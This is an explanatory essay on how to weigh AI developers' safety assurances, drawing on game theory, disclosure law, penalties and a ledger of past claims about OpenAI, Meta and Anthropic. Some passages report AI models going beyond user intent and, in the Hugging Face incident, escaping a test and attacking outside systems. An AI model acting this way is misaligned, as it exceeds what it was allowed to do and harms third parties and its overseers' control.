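Cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without penalty whether they are true or false, can still be informative if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's.

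Suppose a new model's danger is at level 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The developer knows the level and the regulator doesn't. After hearing the developer's statement, the regulator chooses how strict the safeguards must be, on the same scale. The regulator wants the strictness to equal the danger, but the developer wants it to be lower by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

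regulator's loss = (strictness − danger)²

developer's loss = (strictness − (danger − *b*))²

If *b* is 0.4, a developer with a level 3 model wants a strictness of 2.6. If the regulator believes whatever it hears, telling the truth leads to a strictness of 3, which is 0.4 too high for the developer. Claiming level 2 leads to a strictness of 2, which is 0.6 too low, so the developer tells the truth.

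If *b* is 0.75, the same developer wants 2.25 and does better by claiming level 2, so the regulator can no longer trust the stated level. But it can still learn whether the model is at level 4. Suppose it sets strictness to 4 if the developer admits to level 4, and otherwise to 2, the average of the lower levels. A developer with a level 4 model wants 3.25, which is closer to 4 than to 2, so it admits to level 4. If *b* is 1.5, that developer wants 2.5 and does better by claiming a lower level. The regulator should then ignore the statement and always choose 2.5.

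| Gap between their interests (*b*) | The most the statement can convey | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | The exact level | 0 |
| 0.75 | Whether the model is at level 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Nothing | 1.25 |

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved a general version of this result. In its model, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. This suggests another reason why many assurances are vague. "Below the Critical threshold" gives only a range, and a regulator may have more reason to believe it than a precise claim about how dangerous the model is.

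A developer may want permission to release its model no matter how dangerous it is. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that cheap talk conveys nothing if the speaker always wants the same decision. Most developers probably aren't in that position, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. They have more reason to admit a danger that could destroy the company than one that would mainly harm other people.

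Comparisons can be more believable than overall ratings. In an example that Wolitzky describes, a seller has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The buyer would not believe "both are excellent", but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer also gains. In the same way, a developer might credibly say that its model is more dangerous in hacking than in biology, even if nobody should believe its claim that both risks are low. This works only if the developer doesn't mind which danger the regulator worries about. If safeguards against hacking would drive away more customers than safeguards in biology, the developer has a reason to point to biology instead.

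### Honesty while the stakes are low

A good record can mislead an observer if the developer earned it on minor matters. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a situation in which one party does not know the other's motives and has to judge them from conduct. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then benefit from choosing to "cash in" on that reputation.

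For example, suppose a developer's credibility is worth $50 million in future business and one exposed lie would destroy it. A strategic developer that expects to be caught would lie to gain $200 million but not to gain $1 million.

Suppose that an honest developer always tells the truth, while a strategic one does so on 95% of minor matters and 20% of major ones. An observer who starts at 50% and sees ten truthful statements on minor matters should raise the probability that the developer is honest only to about 63%. The chance that the developer's next statement is a lie is then about 2% if it concerns a minor matter and about 30% if it concerns a major one. A single truthful statement on a major matter would have been stronger evidence than all ten, raising the probability of honesty from 50% to 83%.

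An observer should sort a developer's past statements by how much it would have gained by lying. OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 was more prone than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended is evidence of candour, but a strategic developer might admit the same thing if it expected to lose few sales. An admission that delayed a major release would be stronger evidence.

Concern for reputation can also keep a strategic speaker honest for a long time. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a patient player who announces what it will do and then may or may not do it. They find that a reputation for honesty can earn this player a high payoff, at least when its audience is unsure which actions are open to it. A developer that expects to sell models for decades therefore has a reason to stay honest. That reason weakens if one event, such as a share sale or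 the release of a much stronger model, matters more to the company than everything it expects afterwards.

A developer may also distrust a regulator, fearing that it will misuse what the developer discloses. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a case in which the speaker doesn't know whether the listener shares its interests. If the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement starts with unimportant decisions and moves on to important ones as trust grows. A developer that shares only minor test results with a new regulator may be starting small for this reason, so its reticence isn't necessarily a sign of bad results.

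### Costly signals

A developer can make its words more believable by sending costly signals, which are statements or actions that make the sender lose something, either immediately or if it breaks its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds come from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts them by when the sender bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does later.

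| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI developers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical until it has specified strong enough safeguards | OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and can dispute whether a model meets it |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests | The work may be cheap for a large company |
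| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | The access that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, if they keep renewing it | A company can stop renewing it |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Anthropic's work on tools for reading a model's internal activity, which would make later monitoring cheaper | The tools may also improve its products, so it might build them anyway |

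One action can involve more than one kind of cost. When Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models, he tied the company's hands, because critics could accuse it of breaking its word if it released one. Anthropic would also lose sales for as long as the pause lasted, which is an installment cost.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) studies how governments try to convince each other of their good intentions, and argues that a signal is more credible the more it would hurt a sender who was lying. The same test matters for AI developers. A pause in releases would be weak evidence from a company whose next model wasn't ready to sell. Opening test logs to outside experts would be stronger evidence, because it could ruin a company that had lied about the results.

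Opening the logs is also risky for an honest developer, because they may contain trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Yoder finds the same problem between governments. The best-known ways for a country to show peaceful intentions require sacrifices even from a sincere country, unlike many ways of showing that it will fight. If sincere parties often refuse to make such sacrifices, a refusal is weak evidence of dishonesty. For example, assume that a developer is 50% likely to be honest, and that 40% of honest developers and 10% of dishonest ones would open their logs. Opening the logs then raises the probability of honesty to 80% (a likelihood ratio of 4), while refusing lowers it only to 40%.

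People seem to notice large costs more than small ones. Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults, each testing a different kind of cost. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a no-cost one, but a high-cost signal was much more credible. Only reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments were about threats between countries, so the results may not apply to companies. They also measured how credible people found a signal, not how much it deserved to be believed.

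### When silence is bad news

Cheap talk models assume that anyone can lie without penalty. Disclosure theory, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed separately in 1981, assumes that the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out, these are two ends of a range. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can lie about a test, but the lie may seriously harm them if someone later obtains the records.

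Under Grossman and Milgrom's assumption, readers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A developer with a 5 publishes it, because readers would otherwise guess something lower. Readers then know that a silent developer has at most a 4, so a developer with a 4 publishes too, to avoid being taken for something lower. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing.

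Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this prediction in a laboratory experiment (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders tended to reveal high numbers and hide lower ones, as the theory predicts when the audience is trusting. Many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden, unless they got repeated feedback on their errors. Readers of system cards seldom get that feedback, because nobody tells them later what a missing test result was.

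A developer's silence about a test result is stronger evidence of a bad result when the observer knows that the test was run. Suppose good and bad results are equally likely, and the developer would publish a good one 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. If the observer knows that the developer ran the test, silence lowers the probability of a good result from 50% to 25%. If there is only a 50% chance that it ran the test, silence lowers the probability that the result was or would have been good only to about 43%. It therefore helps to ask whether the test took place before asking for the score. A developer that refuses to answer that first question has fewer innocent reasons for its silence, since a yes would reveal no dangerous details.

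Silence in response to an accusation is harder to interpret. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached Critical. A company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing about a possible breach whichever answer is true.

Complete silence is also less common than a partial answer. In the *Deceptive Communication* experiment, people whose interests conflicted with the listener's preferred evading the truth to lying outright, especially when they could evade it by telling only part of it. An observer should therefore check a reassuring statement for what it omits as well as what it gets wrong. If a developer reports only three of the four tests it ran on its previous model, the observer should ask about the fourth.

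### What each audience wants to hear

A developer's incentives depend on whom it is trying to convince. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among the audiences for a developer's statements. Rosenstock also argues that a declaration of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on its own. Such a declaration is informative only if developers who make it behave better than those who don't.

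| Audience | What the developer wants | What it is tempted to say | What a false statement could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Permission to release its models, and few restrictions | The model is below the dangerous level, or the safeguards work | Fines, and stricter supervision |
| Customers | Sales | The model is both powerful and safe | Lawsuits and cancelled contracts |
| Investors | Money at a high valuation | The technology will dominate the market, and the risks are manageable | Lawsuits from shareholders |
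| Recruits | Talented staff | The work is important and the company is responsible | Resignations and leaks |

A safety assurance that convinces a government could save a developer weeks of lost sales. The US administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company had to work "very closely" with the administration before releasing GPT-5.6 in July.

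Customers want both a powerful product and reassurance that it is safe. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also quotes Sam Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." If a developer advertises expert-level skill to customers while telling regulators that its model adds little to an expert's abilities, an observer should ask whether both claims can be true. Sometimes they can, because a model may be excellent at data analysis and poor at laboratory work.

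Companies have an unusual incentive to disclose risks to investors. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a registration statement that describes its material risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of. In November 2026, Anthropic warned in its filing that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. The warning may be sincere, but Anthropic also had a legal reason to include it.

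Recruits are hard to deceive for long, because they become employees and can compare what the company told them with what they see. An assurance that a developer gives to both its staff and the public is slightly better evidence than a public statement alone, especially if former employees agree with it.

The most informative statements are often ones the audience did not want to hear. A developer that tells customers its product is unreliable risks losing sales, so it has little reason to say so unless it believes the claim is true. But a warning that the product is dangerously powerful may attract customers.

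### Warnings as advertising

Critics sometimes argue that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models to make them look powerful. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Brockman said that the incident highlighted how good the models were at cybersecurity, and that defenders should have access to them. OpenAI ended its post about the attack by inviting defenders to apply for that access. These statements show that OpenAI tried to benefit from the attack after it happened, but not that it invented or exaggerated it. Forlini reports that some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident, but that there was no evidence for this and that the company's safety teams were reportedly alarmed.

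Warnings can also lead to restrictions and lawsuits. In November 2026, four civil society groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly." The groups use these statements to argue that the companies knew how dangerous their technology was. A company that only wanted to advertise could have made claims that were less useful to its opponents.

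The timing of a warning can also help show whether it is marketing. According to the same complaint, Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not announce its founding until that December, so he wasn't advertising one of its models. He may still have wanted attention or money for later projects, but his warning is harder to explain as marketing than one that accompanies a product launch.

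A developer risks little by warning about the distant future, because such warnings make its technology sound powerful and nobody can soon prove them wrong. Admitting that a particular safeguard failed on a particular day is riskier, because it suggests incompetence as well as power and gives regulators something to investigate. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack included a claim that its models are very good at hacking and an admission that they escaped from a test. The claim helped to sell the models, so it needs independent support. The admission did more to embarrass OpenAI, so it is easier to believe on the company's word alone.

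### Penalties for false statements

An assurance is stronger evidence when the developer can be penalized if it is false. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on severity.

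The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly believed a claim after careful tests would be protected, but one that believed it after hardly testing might not be. The law therefore discourages careless assurances as well as lies. The ban is also limited to statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim that a chatbot is good for children's mental health would normally fall outside it.

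The European Union's AI Act has larger fines but applies them to a narrower set of statements. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. This offence doesn't cover statements to the press, so a press statement becomes more believable if the developer repeats it in a formal reply to the Commission.

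Several American states have used older consumer-protection laws, which cover ordinary marketing. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite knowing its dangers, and that advertisements did not disclose that it could be wrong. Texas has also sued both. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the state accuses the company of releasing an undertrained product without adequate safeguards, and wants financial penalties and a court order. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

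On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children and other vulnerable users to harm (Mint, 2026). The states want civil penalties and orders to stop misleading claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its protections. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November.

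The states still have to prove the allegations in these filings. The Florida, Texas and October suits also focus mainly on how a chatbot treats its users, so even a win for the states would be weak evidence about whether OpenAI's statements on hacking or biological weapons were accurate. A win would show that a false promise of safety can be expensive, which would make OpenAI's later promises somewhat more credible.

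The November suit by civil society groups has a different effect on incentives. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs say that the companies have been "frank" about the dangers, and ask the court to stop the harm. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can win court orders and the return of money, but not damages or civil penalties. The suit could therefore force the companies to change what they do without fining them for anything they said. It might even discourage candour if developers conclude that an honest warning is more likely than a bland assurance to end up in a lawsuit.

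### Vague praise and opinions

A developer accused of deceiving the public can reply that it never made a factual claim. American courts generally allow sellers some exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable buyer would not rely on it. Some statements in the Florida complaint are vague, such as OpenAI's line that safety is "core to our mission," which is hard to prove false. Others are specific enough to check against test results, such as its claim that ChatGPT agent surpasses human performance on realistic data science tasks "by a significant margin." An assurance that a product is safe for teenagers falls between the two, and a court could reasonably treat it as factual if parents would rely on it.

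Opinions have some protection too. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about registration statements, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the speaker can still mislead investors by leaving out important facts about the opinion's basis. A company that tells investors "We believe our model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" could be misleading them if it has run no tests or its own testers disagree, even if the chief executive believes the statement. The ruling concerns investors, so a court might not apply it to a system card or a press interview.

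These defences give developers a reason to be vague. A precise claim tells the public more, but it also gives a plaintiff something to disprove. An observer can therefore give more weight to a claim that names a test, a score and a date, because the developer took a legal risk it could have avoided by being vaguer.

### Whether the penalty is large enough

A penalty deters a false statement only if the expected cost is greater than the gain. If fines are the only cost, a company that cares only about money will lie when:

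gain from the lie > probability of the fine × size of the fine

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone discovers the lie, a 50% chance that the attorney general then sues, and an 80% chance that the state wins. The probability of a fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, so it deters only lies that would earn the developer less than that. The Florida Attorney General puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, which is more than four million times the expected cost.

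A lie could easily be worth more. If a new model would earn $100 million a month and a false assurance avoided a month's delay, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the lie, given the same 20% chance of being fined. A European fine could come closer to deterring it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million, so a 20% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €120 million.

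The $200,000 figure assumes a single violation, but the state could count a series of statements as separate violations, and 50 violations would raise the expected cost to $10 million. The figure also leaves out the time a lawsuit takes from executives and the damage it may do to the company's reputation, even if the company wins. Florida and Texas have named Altman as a defendant, and an executive may fear a personal judgment more than a fine the company pays. For a large developer, these consequences probably matter more than a single $1 million fine.

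An observer can then estimate how much the penalty should affect belief. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the developer gave an assurance in 30% of the cases where it was false, and hearing it raised the observer's probability that it was true from 50% to 75%. Suppose all of those false assurances came from concealing bad results. If a small fine cut the 30% to 29%, the assurance would raise the probability to only about 76%. If a large fine cut it to 20%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 3 to 4.5, and the probability would be about 82%.

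Large penalties can also make honest developers say less. If cautious lawyers led the developer to give an assurance only 60% of the time when it was true, and 20% of the time when it was false, the ratio would fall back to 3. Silence would then be weaker evidence of bad news, because more of the silent developers could have given the assurance truthfully.

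## Score the developer's earlier assurances

A developer's record on past assurances is some of the best evidence about its next one, but people tend to remember only the few that ended in scandal. A written ledger gives a fairer picture. It has one row for each testable statement, with the date, the speaker, the exact claim, what the developer stood to gain or lose, the outcome and the source.

### Rules for the ledger

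The observer should record each claim in a table when the developer makes it, along with the finding that would refute it. Anyone who waits until the outcome is clear will be tempted to reinterpret the claim to fit. If the developer repeats a claim without new evidence, the repeats belong in the same row as the original.

The observer scores each factual assurance as held, failed or unresolved. "Held" should mean that evidence has confirmed the statement, or that outsiders had a real chance to prove it false and could not. A claim that nobody has been able to check is unresolved, however long it has stood. When a developer corrects a statement, the observer keeps the original row and adds the correction beside it with its own date.

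Promises about conduct need a separate tally from claims about models. "Our model cannot do this" is true or false when the developer says it, but "we will pause if this happens" depends on what the developer does later, so even a sincere promise can end up broken. A developer may also withdraw a promise, or never reach the situation the promise covers. In a combined tally, a developer that describes its models accurately but rarely keeps its promises could look much like one that does the reverse.

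### Meta's denial about Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Rumours soon spread that the company had trained them on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use to grade models. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. On 7 April Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, wrote on X that the claim was "simply not true" and that the company would never do that.

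In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. That is a different practice from the one Al-Dahle denied. A company can choose the model that scores best on each benchmark without training any of them on the questions, so LeCun's account is not a reason to mark the denial as failed.

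LeCun's remark is a good reason to doubt Meta's published scores. He was senior enough to be well informed, although he did not lead the team that built Llama 4. The denial will stay unresolved until someone with access to the training data checks whether it contained the test questions.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

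Florida's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI gave the work only 1% to 2% of its computing power and ran it on older technology and the least powerful chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Fox Business also quotes an email to the board from Jan Leike, who led the team, complaining that OpenAI put products and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. The outlet asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply.

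The 20% and the 1% to 2% may be shares of different totals. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Its pledge would then have been 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 units a year. If the company was using 400 units a year when someone measured the team's share, 5 units would be only 1.25% of the total. The state's figure could be accurate even if OpenAI was on schedule.

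However, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four years. Together with Leike's email, this makes it more likely than not that the company has fallen short, but neither is a measure of the computing power it pledged. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has used on the problem since. Until it does, the promise is disputed, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it.

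### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a new version without that commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one that depends on what competitors do.

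The right entry for the pledge is "withdrawn", with the date. The observer cannot record it as kept, because Anthropic never announced that the conditions for a pause had arisen. Calling it a lie would be wrong, because Anthropic may have meant it in 2023, and it did tell the public when it changed its mind.

A withdrawn promise should still count in the score. People relied on the pledge because it was supposed to bind Anthropic when stopping became expensive, and the company removed it before that happened. A developer that withdraws every promise about to become hard to keep will never break one, so the observer should also count how many promises were still in force when keeping them would have hurt the developer. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of a pause in releasing new advanced models belongs in a new row because it concerns release, not development.

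The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. An observer who marks Anthropic down for this should apply the same rule to the other three.

| Date and speaker | Claim | Kind | Stakes | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta | Meta did not train Llama 4 on test sets | Factual | The reputation of Meta's main AI models | Unresolved | His post on X |
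| July 2023, OpenAI | It will devote 20% of the computing power secured to date to superalignment over four years | Promise | Expensive hardware that could earn money elsewhere | Disputed, and due in July 2027 | OpenAI's announcement, and Fox Business for the allegation |
| 2023, Anthropic | It will pause development if its safeguards cannot keep up | Promise | Sales, and its position against competitors | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Successive versions of its safety policy |

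None of these well-known cases is a clear success or failure. An observer will need to add many more cases to the ledger before calculating a useful percentage.

### How little ten cases settle

Suppose a ledger has ten resolved factual assurances, and eight of them held. The raw success rate is 80%, but raw rates are misleading when there are few cases, since a developer whose only resolved assurance held would score 100%.

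One standard remedy is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every possible accuracy rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the observer sees any evidence. The estimate is then:

estimated accuracy = (held + 1) / (resolved + 2)

For eight successes in ten, the formula gives 9/12, or 75%. It in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a developer with one success and no failures gets 2/3 instead of 100%.

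Ten cases leave a lot of uncertainty around the 75%. If the developer's true accuracy rate is *p*, the probability of any particular sequence of eight successes and two failures is *p*⁸(1 − *p*)². With a uniform prior, the observer's belief in each value of *p* is proportional to this expression. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 48% to 94%, so the developer may be right about half the time or almost always.

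With 80 successes in 100, the estimate would be 79%, and the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Few developers have made 100 separate assurances that outsiders could check.

Small ledgers are also unreliable for ranking developers. If a competitor's record is six successes in ten, its estimated accuracy is 7/12, or 58%. There is still about an 18% chance that the competitor is more accurate than the developer estimated at 75%.

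Unresolved rows add more doubt. If the ledger contains ten unresolved rows and ten resolved ones, the success rate for all twenty statements could be anything from 8/20 (40%) to 18/20 (90%). Assuming the unresolved statements would turn out like the resolved ones is risky, because a developer may be less willing to release evidence about claims it got wrong.

If the developer's next assurance resembles the earlier ones, an observer can start with a 75% probability that it is true. This figure is already based on statements the developer chose to make, so raising it because the developer made the new statement would count the same evidence twice. Other evidence, such as a strong independent test or a model much more capable than the last one, can still move the probability up or down.

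The 75% also measures accuracy rather than honesty, so two honest mistakes would lower it as much as two lies. It helps to record beside each failure whether the developer had evidence against the claim when it made the claim.

### How a ledger can mislead

False assurances get more news coverage than true ones, which usually pass without comment. Few people would have noticed, for example, when Anthropic published its promised sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a developer makes 100 testable statements and 90 are true. An observer who hears about 80% of the false statements but only 20% of the true ones will count 8 false and 18 true, and will put the developer's success rate at 69% instead of 90%.

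Undiscovered failures make a developer's record look better than it is. If 20 of 100 statements are false and outsiders expose only 10 of them, an observer who treats every unchallenged statement as true will record a success rate of 90% instead of 80%. So a claim that nobody could check shouldn't count as one that held up.

The best protection against selective memory is to choose the statements before looking at how they turned out. For example, an observer could list every testable assurance from the summaries of a developer's last five system cards, then look up the outcome of each. A critic who starts with the scandals can learn a lot about particular failures, but not how often the developer fails. That depends on the total number of statements, since ten false statements out of 20 is a much worse record than ten out of 1,000.

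Vague statements, such as OpenAI's line that safety is "core to our mission", don't go in the ledger. A developer could therefore keep a perfect record by saying almost nothing precise, so the observer should also count the assurances that were too vague to include. A developer with two successes from two testable statements has a better percentage than one with eight from ten, but it may have given the public much less information.

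The overall rate can also hide a difference between minor and major matters. Telling the truth when the stakes are low is weak evidence of honesty when they are high, so the observer should calculate a separate rate for each. Suppose that eight of the ten statements concerned minor matters and all held, while the other two concerned major ones and both failed. The same formula gives 9/10, or 90%, for minor statements and 1/4, or 25%, for major ones. Two cases are far too few to trust the 25%, but the combined rate of 75% would be a poor guide to either kind of statement.

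### Scorings by other people

An observer can save work by starting from records that others have compiled, as long as the records measure the right thing. The most methodical is by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting on their limits.

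Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the original text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

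The detailed results also give an average of 22.9% for weight security, but this cannot be right. Only five companies scored anything, and none earned all three available points. Even if all five had earned two, the average would be 20.8%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. A company could also earn a point without doing much. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-made images and audio, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

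The scoring also required judgement. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them before the whole team settled the rest. If both had awarded points at random, at roughly the average rate, they would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. Observers who disagree this often about the outcomes in a ledger should treat small differences between developers as meaningless.

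The study is useful for the tally of promises, but it cannot show whether a developer's claims about its models were true. It also doesn't cover events after 2024.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader and more recent assessment. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

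These grades are no substitute for a record of factual assurances. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so a developer could raise its grade by lying convincingly in its system cards. The index does report that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. But this compares a company's general tone with its general behaviour, so an observer would still have to find and check the specific statements.

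Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Nathan Calvin works. Calvin criticised OpenAI's reading of its own safety policy in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Reviewers who are less worried about AI might have graded the same evidence more generously, though that doesn't make these grades wrong. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies whose models customers can download and fit with their own safety controls.

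ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* most resembles a ledger but has the weakest method. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, began compiling it in January 2025. The collection pairs what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. A version from September 2025 covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. It includes no kept promises and doesn't explain how the group chose its examples, so it can't show how often either company's words and actions match.

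Several of the pairs are not contradictions. One contrasts Sam Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later claim that advanced AI would change the world less than people think. Altman may have changed his mind, and both statements are predictions that nobody can check yet. ControlAI also lists this pair twice, which inflates any count of the entries.

According to another, more useful entry, Anthropic said it would not work to advance the state of the art in AI capabilities, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described it as outperforming competitors' models. If Anthropic made that promise, the release looks like strong evidence that the company broke it. But the collection only paraphrases the promise, so an observer needs to use the collection as a source of leads and find the promise's original words, date and speaker before recording it.

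### Whether audiences reward accuracy

A ledger can also affect a developer's behaviour. If customers, investors and regulators more readily believe developers with accurate records, each developer has a reason to protect its own. There is little direct evidence of this effect among AI companies, but accounting researchers have studied a similar situation for decades. Managers often forecast their company's earnings, investors decide how far to believe them, and the company later publishes the actual figure.

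Investors do seem to reward accuracy. *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) studied 23,822 forecasts that American companies made between 1996 and 2008. Share prices moved more in the three days around a forecast if the company's previous forecasts had been accurate. *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (Miller, 2009) reviewed the wider research and also concluded that markets value a reputation for frequent, accurate forecasts.

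Investors also appear to doubt less credible companies too much. Suppose the market expects earnings of 5 cents a share and a manager forecasts 10. If investors distrust the manager, they may raise their expectations only to 7 cents, and the share price will rise again when the company reports 10. Ng and colleagues found this pattern on average. An investor who bought shares after the best forecast news and bet against shares after the worst would have earned an abnormal return of 4.6% over the next three months, because prices had not moved far enough at first. For companies with accurate records, this return was about 3 percentage points lower. A poor record is a reason to discount a statement, but people can discount it too much.

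Audiences may also trust bad news too readily. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken of forecasts from 600 companies between 1996 and 2000. Investors were sceptical of forecasts that were better than analysts expected, but they accepted bad news at face value, even though it was just as likely to be biased. Managers in industries with few competitors, for example, had a reason to issue gloomy forecasts to discourage new competitors. An observer should therefore record and check a developer's warnings as well as its reassurances.

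Rogers and Stocken also found that managers biased their forecasts more when they were less likely to be caught. An earnings forecast can be checked against the real figure, which the company must publish by a set date. A claim about an unreleased model's abilities or motives may never be checked, so a developer has less reason to worry that a false claim will damage its record.

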